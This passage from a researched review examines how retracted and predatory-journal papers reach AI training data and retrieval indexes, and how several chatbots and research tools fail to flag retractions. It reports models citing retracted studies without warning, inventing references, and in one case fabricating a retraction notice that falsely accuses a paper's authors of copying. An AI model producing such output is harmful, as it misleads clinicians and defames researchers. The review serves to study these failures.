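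The "RETRACTED:" prefix seems to help when it survives. The test set for *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) happened to include three retracted articles whose titles began with it. Language models given the full text recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases, though nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

The metadata field that marks a paper as retracted is easy to overlook. PubMed keeps the retraction status under publication type, so a script that collects only the title, abstract, journal and year will drop it without producing an error. If a database puts the label in different fields for different papers, a script that checks only one field will miss the labels in the others.

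Older copies may never have had a label. A journal such as *The Lancet* can change its own web page and PDF, but it can't change a manuscript in a university repository or a PDF on a course page, like the copy of the 2013 PREDIMED report at Sapienza. A downloadable dataset has the same problem on a larger scale, because its contents date from the day someone compiled it. Software that removes duplicate papers may also keep the unlabelled copy and discard the labelled one.

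Finally, the software splits the paper into passages, perhaps twenty, and the title and its prefix may appear only in the first. A passage about the children's symptoms then has no label, unless the developer attaches the retraction status to every passage. NISO's running header could repeat the warning throughout the PDF, but programs that extract text often remove headers, and a watermark stored as an image contains no text to extract. The PDF is sometimes the only version left, because some publishers take down the web version of a retracted article, as NISO notes.

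In *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper about AI systems that automate research, Chauhan (2026) points out that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if its context omits the retraction status. An experiment on European Union law by Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, suggests how much a label can matter. Gracia gave five language models 59 pairs of passages, each pair containing an original with an error and its official correction, and asked which passage applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

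The labels made that task easy, and results from legal provisions may not apply to clinical trials. Still, the larger models used the labels when they had them, so the loss of labels before the text reaches a model may be a bigger problem than the model's ability to interpret them.

### Retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia also looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a large dataset of scientific papers that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023 and that developers use to train language models. Gracia took 38,422 papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted before December 2022 and searched the dataset for their titles and years of publication. It contained about 12,229 of them, roughly one in three. These retractions all predate the dataset's release, so its compilers could in principle have removed or labelled the papers.

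The dataset contained about 8,831 of the 18,553 retracted health and biology papers searched for, or 48 per cent. By subtraction, the proportion in all other fields was about 17 per cent.

Most of the retracted papers had lost their retraction label. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, the corpus did not mention the retraction for 115, or 79 per cent (95% interval 72 to 85). At that rate, about 9,700 papers in the whole count would be unlabelled. Not all of these papers are false. Among the matches, 27 per cent of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, 22 per cent a paper mill or manipulated peer review, 11 per cent plagiarism, 10 per cent duplicate publication, and 7 per cent falsified or fabricated data. These groups overlap because notices often give more than one reason.

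Matching by title is imperfect, since one piece of work can appear under the same title in two places. Gracia's first check of the method failed, with only 25 of 30 matches confirmed. Gracia left the method unchanged, found that 145 of 150 new matches were right, and reduced the raw count of 12,651 in proportion. The dataset probably contains more papers that journals have since retracted than this estimate, because the count covers only papers with a unique title of at least 30 characters and only retractions before December 2022.

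The 79 per cent figure is less secure because Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did all the readings, and separate sessions of the same model checked them. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at legal examples and not at the retracted papers. If Claude tends to overlook brief mentions of a retraction, its second reading could repeat the mistake, and the true figure would be lower. A librarian could recheck 145 papers in a few days.

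Gracia is also the study's sole author and a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and has filed patent applications. Loxyn would benefit from a finding that AI datasets are full of uncorrected errors. However, Gracia wrote down and timestamped the plan for the retraction count before the first results, published the data, and reported the failed checks. These steps make deliberate selection of results less likely, but they do not make the readings accurate.

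Even if the count is right, it concerns a dataset for training models, and Gracia tested no medical assistant. A search index built from peS2o would include its retracted papers unless the developers checked each paper against a current list of retractions. It is harder to say how training on such papers affects a model's answers. In the legal part of the study, a model trained on a collection containing uncorrected EU laws favoured the erroneous wording 53.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent for the model it was built from. Gracia had expected the trained model to favour it more often.

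### How articles from predatory journals get into PubMed

Health and biology papers may be so common in peS2o because much biomedical research is free to copy. Since 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required researchers to deposit papers in PubMed Central if it funded the work. Articles from predatory journals also enter PubMed Central under this rule.

*Publishing trends of journals with manuscripts in PubMed Central* (Topper and Boehr, 2018) describes how articles enter the archive. Some journals have an agreement with PubMed Central and send it their published articles directly. For other journals, the author uploads the accepted manuscript. NIH does not tell researchers where to publish. If the journal is new to the National Library of Medicine, a cataloguer creates a record for it and library staff decide whether it meets their collection standards, but the manuscript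 goes into PubMed Central either way. PubMed includes PubMed Central's citations, so the article can turn up in an ordinary PubMed search (University of Pittsburgh Health Sciences Library System).

Topper and Boehr, who worked at the library, examined 738 publications that it had declined to collect but that entered its catalogue this way between August 2015 and August 2016. Most were outside its subject area, but 196 came from publishers whose practices had failed the library's review, compared with 4 of 571 in a similar set from 2008–2009. Of the 273 publications classified as medicine, 134 (49 per cent) came from such publishers. The OMICS Group had the most, with 49 manuscripts in 37 journals. The US Federal Trade Commission was then suing OMICS, alleging that it made false claims and hid its fees from authors until it had accepted their articles.

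These manuscripts are still a small part of what authors deposit. Of the 196 publications, 133 had one manuscript in PubMed, 47 had two to four, and one had seven, for a total of 234 to 328. The deposit system handled more than 65,000 manuscripts in the same twelve months, so the share was about half a per cent at most. This estimate leaves out 15 publications for which Topper and Boehr give no count, and any journal already in the catalogue. It is also a decade old, and the rise since 2008–2009 suggests that the share could be higher now.

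These articles should not all be called predatory or assumed to be bad. Topper and Boehr note that many of the publishers the library rejects may only lack the knowledge or money to run a journal well. NIH had funded the research, so it may well be better than the other work in those journals. A deposited manuscript also doesn't mean the library has accepted the whole journal, so a study that counts every journal with one such manuscript as "in PubMed" will exaggerate how many predatory journals have passed the library's checks.

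Those distinctions rarely reach an AI assistant. The library records its decision in the journal's catalogue entry, separately from the article's text. An index built from PubMed Central's full text would therefore contain the manuscript without that decision, just as it can contain a retracted paper without its retraction notice.

### The chance that an answer draws on one

The earlier formula for the chance of retrieving at least one bad paper, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also applies to passages, where *p* is the unreliable share of the index and *k* is the number of passages retrieved. For ten passages, the chance of retrieving at least one unreliable passage is about 2 per cent when *p* = 0.002, which is close to the National Academies' upper limit for retractions in any one year, and about 65 per cent when *p* = 0.1.

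Retrieving twenty passages raises these figures to about 4 and 88 per cent. Retrieving more passages therefore makes it more likely that an unreliable one is included, although it also puts more sound passages beside each unreliable one. Retraction labels help little if they are often lost. If 79 per cent of retracted passages have lost their labels, as in Gracia's sample, the chance of retrieving at least one unlabelled retracted passage among ten at *p* = 0.002 is still about 1.6 per cent.

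Gracia's count of 12,229 is a number of papers, not a share of the dataset, so it doesn't give *p*. Even a correct overall share would be wrong for many questions, because retracted papers cluster by topic. Publishers often retract in batches, and a batch can come from one specialised journal. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts 494 retracted articles in the *International Wound Journal* in 2025. A nurse asking how to dress a leg ulcer is far more likely to retrieve one of these than a cardiologist asking about statins is.

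If 1 per cent of the papers in an index are retracted and they are spread evenly, a system that retrieves ten papers per question will include at least one retracted paper in 9.6 per cent of its answers. If they all belong to one of twenty equally sized topics, they make up 20 per cent of the papers on that topic. With questions spread evenly over the topics, only 4.5 per cent of answers then include a retracted paper. But for questions on the affected topic the chance is 89 per cent, and the system retrieves two such papers on average. When retracted papers are clustered like this, a calculation based on their overall share overstates how many answers are affected and badly understates the risk for someone who asks about that topic.

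Even within a topic, the ten retrieved passages may not be independent. Several can come from one long article, or from a preprint, a deposited manuscript and a published version of the same study. A model could then treat one retracted trial as three trials that agree. To estimate the risk for wound care, a developer would have to run typical wound-care questions, trace each retrieved passage to its study, and count the retracted studies.

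## Do medical and research assistants repeat retracted findings?

When a search returns a retracted study, an assistant can leave it out of the answer, or cite it and tell the user that it was retracted. Tests of assistants on retracted papers have repeatedly found answers that use the study without saying it was retracted. The failure rates range from about one in ten answers to all of them, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked.

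### Finding, relying and warning

For a retracted paper to mislead a user this way, the tool has to find it, rely on it in the answer, and fail to warn the user. The chance of all this happening is a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(unwarned use) = P(find) × P(rely | find) × P(no warning | rely)

Suppose a tool finds the retracted paper for 80 per cent of questions, relies on it in half of those answers, and omits the warning in a quarter of the answers that rely on it. It will use the paper without warning on 10 per cent of questions. A tool that finds the paper for only 10 per cent of questions, always relies on it and never warns will also score 10 per cent. The second tool's score is this low only because it rarely finds the paper, so better search would make it more dangerous.

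A tool can be right to return a retracted paper. Someone writing the history of a treatment needs to find it, and so does a doctor whose patient has brought in a printout. Relying on the paper can also be harmless if other studies support its finding. Failing to warn the user about the retraction is harder to excuse, because the user then has no reason to check.

### Do the tools find retracted papers?

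Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested this on stem-cell research. They searched PubMed for records with "stem cell" and either "retraction" or "retracted" in the title, and kept 93 research articles, excluding reviews and clinical trials. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question and put it once to each of three models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3). For one paper, they asked which study concludes that exosomes (tiny particles that cells release) from bone-marrow stem cells might help treat a brain cancer if they carry extra amounts of a certain microRNA.

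The retracted paper is the correct answer to a question of that form, so naming it counts as a successful search. The model's only possible fault is naming the paper without mentioning the retraction. The table gives the results for the 93 questions. The number of answers without a warning comes from subtracting the number that mentioned the retraction from the number that used the paper.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Used it without a warning | Invented a reference |
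|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 28 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 37 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

These figures come from the paper's table, and some differ from those in its text. At one point the text says Grok 3 used 53 retracted papers instead of 69. The higher figure is probably right, because the text also says Grok 3 and ChatGPT had 59 of these papers in common, which is impossible if Grok 3 used only 53. The text also gives ChatGPT 47 warnings instead of 46, which makes little difference.

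DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, by far the fewest of any model, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It usually gave a plausible title, and later in the test it added authors, a journal and a year. When the researchers looked up these titles, they found nothing for most of them. Some searches brought up the retracted paper itself, probably because a title made up from the wording of the question will resemble the title of the paper behind it. A user who looked up such a reference would also find the retracted paper.

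Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 unretracted papers from the same journals and years as the first 20 retracted ones. DeepSeek identified none and invented details for all 20, so its low use of retracted papers reflects a general failure to find papers. Grok 3 gave the correct title for 16 of the 20 (80 per cent), compared with the 74 per cent of questions on which it used a retracted paper. ChatGPT named 8 of the first 10 and linked to a directly relevant article for each of the other 10. Twenty papers are too few to detect a small difference, but these results don't suggest that Grok 3 or ChatGPT avoids papers because they were retracted.

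Tools built for researchers also find retracted papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay recalls trying eight such tools, including Elicit, Undermind and the "Deep Research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentorship in science. He turned the paper's title into a question, and the tools retrieved and summarised the paper. This was an informal test of one paper from outside medicine, and a question made from a title gives the retriever an almost perfect match.

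### Retracted papers in topic overviews

A doctor or student who is new to a subject is more likely to ask for an overview than to ask which study reached a given conclusion. Labenbacher and colleagues based their test on requests for overviews. They used the ten most-cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list and the five papers retracted closest to 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, including Wakefield's paper on vaccination and autism, the 2013 PREDIMED report, and a non-randomised trial of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin for COVID-19.

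For each paper, the researchers put five requests to each tool:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, identified by its title and authors.
4. State whether the paper is retracted.
5. Explain why it is retracted.

They used the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, opened a new chat for each paper, and submitted each of the 675 prompts twice. Two researchers rated every answer as right or wrong. In an overview or a list, an answer was wrong if it included the retracted paper without saying that it was retracted. Vague descriptions such as "controversial" or "heavily criticized" did not count as a warning.

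| Tool | Retracted paper in overview or list, no warning (of 15) | All five answers right (of 15) | Rating changed when asked again (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 8 | 0 | 7 |

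Across all nine tools, the retracted paper appeared without a warning in 43 of 135 cases, or 32 per cent. The rate was 26 per cent for the six general chatbots and 44 per cent for the three research tools, Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace. The study's abstract slightly overstates the problem when it puts the error rate above 40 per cent "in several tools", because only SciSpace exceeded 40 per cent and four others were at exactly 40 per cent.

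These rates are hard to interpret mainly because a tool gets full marks for any overview that omits the retracted paper, whatever the reason. Copilot's 2 in 15 could mean that it found nearly all the papers and labelled most of them, or that it found only two and labelled neither. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool rejected a paper, had an outdated database or selected better articles.

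The researchers later added a control group of papers that had not been retracted, to estimate how often the tools find a given paper. They report that the tools found the paper in "up to 90%" of cases, which is the top of a range, not an average. They ran the controls on newer versions of the tools, so the result can't be compared with the earlier scores. A control group run at the same time would have shown whether Copilot avoids retracted papers or just cites few papers of any kind.

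Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the tools. By a standard formula for small samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Copilot's rate runs from about 4 to 38 per cent, and SciSpace's from about 30 to 75 per cent. The researchers call their comparisons between tools exploratory, and the difference of one paper between Copilot and Gemini is no reason to choose one over the other.

The choice of papers makes it even harder to generalise. Ten of the fifteen are among the most-cited retracted papers. A heavily cited paper is probably easier to find than an ordinary one, which would raise the rate. Its retraction has probably also had more publicity, so the tools should warn about it more often, which would lower the rate. These effects may not cancel out, and 32 per cent is a poor guide to how the tools handle an obscure laboratory study retracted in a batch of several hundred.

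The prompts were also unlike the questions that doctors ask, because the researchers entered keywords as a single string. Some of the papers had no keywords, so the researchers had ChatGPT 4 produce them, which they knew might favour ChatGPT. When they had Claude, Gemini and Perplexity produce keywords as well, any two models agreed on 68 to 78 per cent of them. The advantage is therefore probably small, but it would help the two ChatGPT versions, which were among the better performers.

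Finally, the scoring gives the same weight to every unflagged citation of a paper on the list, though some are more harmful than others. Citing the 2013 PREDIMED report does little harm, since the corrected version found much the same, but an overview of vaccine safety that presents Wakefield's paper as ordinary evidence could do real damage.

### Do they warn when the paper is in front of them?

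In the remaining three requests, the user names the paper, so a tool is much less likely to score well by accident. A perfect score also requires a clean overview and list, so the scores show roughly where each tool failed. Copilot's overview and list were both clean for 13 of the 15 papers, but it got all five answers right for only four, so for nine papers it failed on the summary or a direct question about retraction. Claude's overview and list were both clean for only nine papers, but it got a perfect score for seven of them. Copilot's good result in overviews is therefore weak evidence that it will warn a user who already has the paper.

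The three research tools passed the first stage in 25 of 45 cases and never got all five answers right. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on fixed databases that are rarely updated from PubMed and similar sources. They did not test this explanation, and it fits some of the papers badly. *The Lancet* had retracted Wakefield's paper fifteen years earlier, so any database compiled since then could have included the retraction. A tool that only summarises abstracts might also be unable to answer a direct question about a paper's status, and one such failure reduces the score for all five requests to zero. The zeros show that these tools were unreliable for checking retractions in mid-2025, but the unflagged rates of 6 to 8 in 15 are a better guide to their performance in ordinary searches.

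The wording of the last request is also a weakness. Asking why a paper "is retracted" reveals the retraction, so a tool could agree and supply a likely reason without having any record of it. The researchers say they focused on whether a tool flagged the retraction and did not closely examine whether it gave the right reason, so some of the answers they accepted may give a wrong reason.

#### The result for OpenEvidence

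OpenEvidence is the only product in these tests built for clinicians. Labenbacher and colleagues analysed it separately because it covers only the health literature and returned data for only some of the papers. According to the abstract of their accepted manuscript, it got everything right for 2 of 13 papers (15 per cent). In the published abstract, they report that it performed strongly in topic overviews but had low accuracy in identifying retracted articles.

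The "2 of 13" result understates how well OpenEvidence performed, at least for the way doctors mostly use it. It did well on the overview request, which resembles a doctor's question about how to treat a condition. It seems to have failed mainly when the researchers named a retracted paper and asked about it, which matters to a doctor who has heard of a particular study and wants to know whether to believe it.

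It isn't clear why the overviews were good. OpenEvidence may remove retracted papers from its index, or it may favour recent guidelines and reviews over the old and famous papers that made up most of the sample. Removal should protect most questions, but if the system only favours newer sources, a question on a narrow topic with few reviews could still bring up a retracted study. With only thirteen papers, the 95 per cent interval for the perfect-score rate runs from about 4 to 42 per cent, which overlaps with the results for most of the free chatbots.

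#### Warnings in the stem-cell answers

The stem-cell test allows a cleaner estimate of how often a model warns, because Yao and colleagues recorded both whether an answer used the retracted paper and whether it mentioned the retraction. They report that ChatGPT warned in 49 per cent of its answers to all 93 questions and Grok 3 in 34 per cent, but a model can't be expected to warn about a paper it hasn't found. Among answers that did use a retracted paper, ChatGPT gave no warning in 28 of 74 (38 per cent) and Grok 3 gave none in 37 of 69 (54 per cent). When ChatGPT did warn, it gave a reason for the retraction each time and advised the user to interpret the data with caution.

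Both models may warn less often in everyday use than they did in this study. The researchers found their papers by searching PubMed titles for "retraction" or "retracted", so the sample favours papers that are clearly labelled as retracted. The experience with peS2o suggests that many copies of retracted papers have no such label.

The questions also came one after another, and almost all of them concerned retracted papers. Yao and colleagues noticed that as a session went on, Grok 3's answers grew more detailed and commented more on the credibility of sources, particularly on retractions. The pattern started again after each pause. A model that has just mentioned several retractions may be more likely to mention the next one. A doctor who asks only one question would not get any such benefit.

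None of the models wrongly described any of the 20 control papers as retracted. But with so few papers, the test could have missed a false-alarm rate of up to about 15 per cent. DeepSeek's result is not evidence that it avoids false alarms, because it didn't identify any of the papers.

#### Conflicting figures for cancer imaging

Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but smaller test on cancer imaging. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, is an author of both this study and the stem-cell study, so the two are not fully independent. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, Gu's team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. If those three were among the five, two of the 21 answers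 (about 10 per cent) used a retracted paper without a warning.

Labenbacher and colleagues give a very different figure for what they cite as the same study. They say ChatGPT referred to retracted cancer studies without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70 per cent of prompts, which would be at least 15 of the 21 answers. Five answers cannot produce that figure, however they are counted. It would also be far above the result of the stem-cell test, in which GPT-4o used a retracted paper without warning on 30 per cent of all questions.

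The press report gives counts and quotes Gu, so its version is easier to believe. Still, the 70 per cent figure appears in a peer-reviewed journal, and others may well repeat it. The study itself is the best source for anyone citing its rate.

#### 6,510 reports without a mention

The most extreme result comes from a test that required no searching. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 retracted or otherwise questioned papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o mini, a small version of the model behind ChatGPT, each paper's title and abstract and asked it to grade the research. They did this 30 times per paper, producing 6,510 reports.

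The researchers searched the reports for words such as "retract", "error", "ethical" and "violation" and read the matches. No report mentioned a retraction, a correction, or any error relevant to either. The instructions used the criteria of the UK's national assessment of university research, which grades work from one star to four. The average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading") for 73 per cent of the papers.

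The model's training cutoff doesn't explain this, because only 8 of the 217 papers (4 per cent) attracted their first serious criticism after its training data ended on 1 October 2023. A paper's grade also had almost no correlation with its online attention (−0.06). The 27 papers with average grades below 2.5 stars might be an exception, since the model could have associated them with bad publicity without saying so. The reports on them mostly cited weak methods or a lack of novelty, and for five papers they described the topic as controversial.

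The study also includes a small, accidental test of what happens when the model sees a retraction notice. For two papers, the researchers submitted the text of a notice instead of the abstract, and they excluded both papers once they noticed. The model gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum. This fits Gracia's finding that models use a correction label when they have one. But a retraction notice contains no research to grade, so the model might have given any short administrative text one star.

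The figure of 0 in 6,510 can't be treated as a rate for medical assistants, for three reasons. First, the model had no live web search, so its only information about retractions came from training. Second, the researchers didn't ask it about retraction, and the grading criteria steered it towards originality and rigour as they appear in the abstract. Third, not all the papers in the sample had been retracted. Before dropping the two papers with misplaced notices, Thelwall and colleagues had 219, of which 144 had retraction notices, 9 had been withdrawn and 26 had been retracted and then replaced or republished. Most of the rest had only a correction, an expression of concern or unofficial criticism, and failing to mention a correction is less serious than failing to mention a retraction.

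The result shows that a model does not always report what it has learned about a notorious paper, even when the information would be useful. A person asked to assess a paper's quality would be expected to mention its retraction. Asking directly about retractions does not reliably help either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots gave inconsistent answers when asked to pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132.

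### Do the answers rely on the retracted finding?

A citation shows that a tool found a paper, but not how much the answer depends on it. An overview might cite a retracted trial alongside nine sound ones that agree with each other, and its conclusion would be the same without the retracted trial. Or the retracted trial might be the only evidence for the recommended treatment. The overview test counts one error in either case. This distinction doesn't apply to the stem-cell test, where the question was a request for a study, so the study was the whole answer.

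Thelwall and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance in a follow-up that asked about claims instead of papers. They extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers in their set, excluding papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations. The simplest claim was "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". They asked GPT-4o mini whether each claim was true, ten times per claim, without mentioning the paper. This is much closer to how a patient or doctor would ask.

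Of the 610 answers, 267 (44 per cent) called the claim true or probably true, 58 (10 per cent) said that research supported it, and 79 (13 per cent) called it partly true. The researchers included the "partly true" answers when they reported that the model responded positively two-thirds of the time. Without those answers, the share is 53 per cent. Only seven answers (1 per cent) called the claim false outright, though another 22 per cent said it was not established or lacked support.

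A claim from a retracted paper can be true, so the model was not necessarily wrong in half or two-thirds of its answers. Thelwall and colleagues say that most of the 61 claims are difficult to check without specialist knowledge, but they identified one that was clearly false. It named an extinct species as the earliest known cheetah, but the only fossil of that species is a forgery. The paper was retracted in 2012, and the model still endorsed the claim more than a decade later.

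The study also has no comparison group. If the model answers yes to 53 per cent of claims from retracted papers and 55 per cent of similar claims from sound ones, retraction makes little difference to its answers. If it answers yes to 90 per cent of claims from sound papers, it has learned something that separates unreliable findings from sound ones. The researchers could have found out which was the case by also testing 61 claims from unretracted papers in the same fields.

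For each of five claims, all ten of the model's answers expressed doubt. Three of these claims were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), one was about hearing aids and dementia, and one was about proteins on the surface of white blood cells. Thelwall and colleagues think that the model had either been trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19 or been given special safeguards for it.

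Either explanation would mean that models are protected mainly on questions about famous public-health disputes. There is no public debate about whether a certain microRNA slows the growth of bone tumours, so a model is unlikely to have read any criticism of a retracted paper on the subject, and a developer is unlikely to have written a safeguard.

To measure reliance properly, someone would have to ask the same clinical question with and without the retracted paper in the index and see whether the advice changes. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial assistant because they don't control what it searches. A developer could do it easily, and so could a researcher with an open model and a copy of PubMed's abstracts.

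### Different answers to the same question

A tool that usually gives a warning may not give one when asked the same question again. When Labenbacher and colleagues repeated their questions, every tool changed some of its answers enough to alter the rating. ChatGPT 4 did so for 2 of 75 questions and Consensus for 19, or about one in four. The low figure for ChatGPT 4 doesn't necessarily mean it was accurate, since a tool can give the same wrong answer each time.

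Thelwall and colleagues found the same kind of variation in the answers about claims. Asked about each of the 61 claims ten times, GPT-4o mini said that 38 were true at least once, but only 12 every time. For five of the 38, it also said at least once that the claim was unproven or untrue, so two people asking the same question could get conflicting answers.

Some of the measured variation comes from the people who scored the answers. When a second person sorted the 610 answers into categories, the two coders' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). For the nine-tool test, Labenbacher and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 overall and only 0.43 for Perplexity. Raters can find it hard to decide whether a hedged sentence amounts to a warning, and a hurried user will find it at least as hard.

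This variation matters especially for the stem-cell results, because Yao and colleagues asked each model each question only once. Their intervals for ChatGPT's use of retracted papers (70 to 87 per cent) and for its warnings (39 to 59 per cent) account for the limited number of papers. They don't measure how often the same question would have produced a warning on a second attempt.

### How current the results are

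None of these retraction results comes from a model released in 2026. Labenbacher and colleagues published in May 2026 but finished collecting their main data in September 2025. GPT-4o mini, which produced the 6,510 reports that did not mention a retraction, was more than a year old by then. The nine-tool test covered only free versions, and the researchers note that paid versions may search better.

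Newer tools may not have improved in every respect. Thelwall and colleagues note that by June 2025 OpenAI was describing systems that combine what a model has learned with live web sources. Live search should make warnings more common, because it can reach the retraction notice, but it can also return papers that the older model would never have found. In the formula, P(find) rises while P(no warning | rely) falls, so the product could move either way. DeepSeek-v3 shows how much P(find) might rise. With a good search engine, it would stop inventing most of its references and, for questions like those in the stem-cell test, start citing retracted papers instead.

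## Can a language model tell that a paper has been retracted?

When an assistant cites a retracted paper without a warning, its model may have no record of the retraction or may fail to use the record it has. A better prompt could fix only the second problem. Researchers have therefore asked models directly whether particular papers are retracted. Models without web access recognised fewer than one in five famous retractions.

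Retraction usually leaves a paper's wording unchanged, so a reader has to remember the retraction or look it up. The abstract of the 2013 PREDIMED report, for example, reads the same now as it did before the journal withdrew it. A paper's quality can be judged at least partly from its text, but quality is not a reliable guide to retraction status, because many weak papers are never retracted and some retracted ones read well.

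### 161 famous retractions

Mike Thelwall tested three language models' recall of retractions in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* He reused papers from the set behind the 6,510 quality reports, keeping the 161 that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before any of the models' training data ended. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, so their retractions were especially likely to be mentioned in the training data.

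The models were GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they had no web access in this test. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to say whether the paper had been retracted, explain why, and copy out the retraction notice.

GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18 per cent), Gemma 25 (16 per cent) and DeepSeek 19 (12 per cent). All three recognised the same 14 papers. Independent guesses at those rates would have coincided on fewer than one, so the models weren't guessing. Combining them would help little, because together they recognised 36 papers, only seven more than GPT OSS alone, and missed the other 125.

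Even when a model correctly called a paper retracted, its explanation was often wrong. It often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to "data fabrication". The passages Thelwall quotes from the official notice say that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and that others had questioned its electrical data, but they do not mention fabrication.

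When the models answered no, they often gave the reason that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Thelwall takes this as a sign that they had only scanned the text and had not used what they learned in training. He may have encouraged this by instructing them to answer the question about the article "from its title and abstract". Asking what they had learned about the paper might have produced a higher score. He tried only one wording, so 12 to 18 per cent is not a firm upper limit on what these models have learned.

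### False alarms

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. Given the full text, the models wrongly labelled a paper as retracted 55 times (40 by GPT OSS and 15 by Gemma) and gave 48,977 correct answers, an error rate of 0.11 per cent. Given only the title and abstract, they wrongly labelled a paper as retracted 28 times, or in about 0.06 per cent of the usable answers.

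However, in the full-text test another 46,968 responses, almost half of those counted, gave no answer or ignored the required format. No single model could have produced that many. The counts also fall about 6,200 short of three responses per paper. The low error rate therefore describes only the answers that Thelwall could use, and the rate among the others may differ.

When retractions are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can make most of a model's warnings false. Suppose 20 papers in a collection of 10,000 are retracted, and a model recognises 15 per cent of retractions and wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of sound papers. It would flag three retracted papers and about six sound ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false, and it would miss 17 retractions. The true proportion of false warnings would probably be higher, because the 15 per cent comes from famous papers, which a model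 is more likely to recognise.

A false claim of retraction can also look convincing. A model invented a full retraction notice for one paper in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*. The notice, supposedly from a different journal, falsely alleged copied text, equations and figures. The prompt had asked for a copy of the notice, which may have encouraged the model to write one. A doctor who received such an answer might discard a sound study or repeat a false accusation against its authors.

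### Why criticism of a paper is no substitute

Thelwall wondered whether the false claims arose because the models had detected serious errors in those papers. He gave the models the full texts again and asked whether each paper contained "clear errors" in its methods, with an instruction to leave out anything uncertain. They reported clear errors in most of the papers. Among usable answers for the journal *Healthcare*, the share reporting clear errors was 86 per cent for DeepSeek, 94 per cent for GPT OSS and 99 per cent for Gemma.

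The results depended more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall informally checked the claims for 30 papers. Some were wrong, and some were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. In two papers, the alleged error was plausible but too complex for him to be sure.

GPT OSS finds clear errors in 94 per cent of ordinary *Healthcare* papers, so its criticism is almost no evidence that a paper has been retracted. Even if it found clear errors in every retracted paper, its criticism would raise the odds of retraction by a factor of only 1/0.94, or about 1.06. Models can also err in the other direction, as when GPT-4o mini gave high grades to most of the questionable papers that Thelwall and colleagues submitted.

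The wording of a paper gives a weak indication of fraud. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly all matched on topic as well. The fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives, which Markowitz interprets as a lack of the detail that comes from having done the work. A statistical model using over 100 such language features classified 71.6 per cent of the papers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A model based on individual words and word pairs reached 75.6 per cent.

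These results are much less useful outside a sample that is half fraudulent. The first model caught 75 per cent of the fraudulent papers but also flagged 32 per cent of the genuine ones. In the collection of 10,000, even if all 20 retractions were for fraud, it would flag 15 of them along with about 3,200 genuine papers. Most retractions also fall outside this definition of fraud, which excludes honest error and plagiarism. Only 1,540 (9 per cent) of the 16,663 retraction notices in Markowitz's collection met it.

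Trained detectors such as Pub-Guard-LLM are also designed to judge the paper. Chen and colleagues' prompt asks whether a paper *should* be retracted, given its abstract and the reputations of its authors and journal. A correct yes can identify a fake that no journal has caught, but it doesn't show that the paper has been retracted.

### The Boldt reference list

In the congress abstract *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua*, Reis, Fago and colleagues (2025) from Konradin Metze's group at the State University of Campinas in Brazil describe giving 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. They wrote in the prompt that the user was preparing a paper from an old database and feared that some of the references had since been retracted, and they asked which ones.

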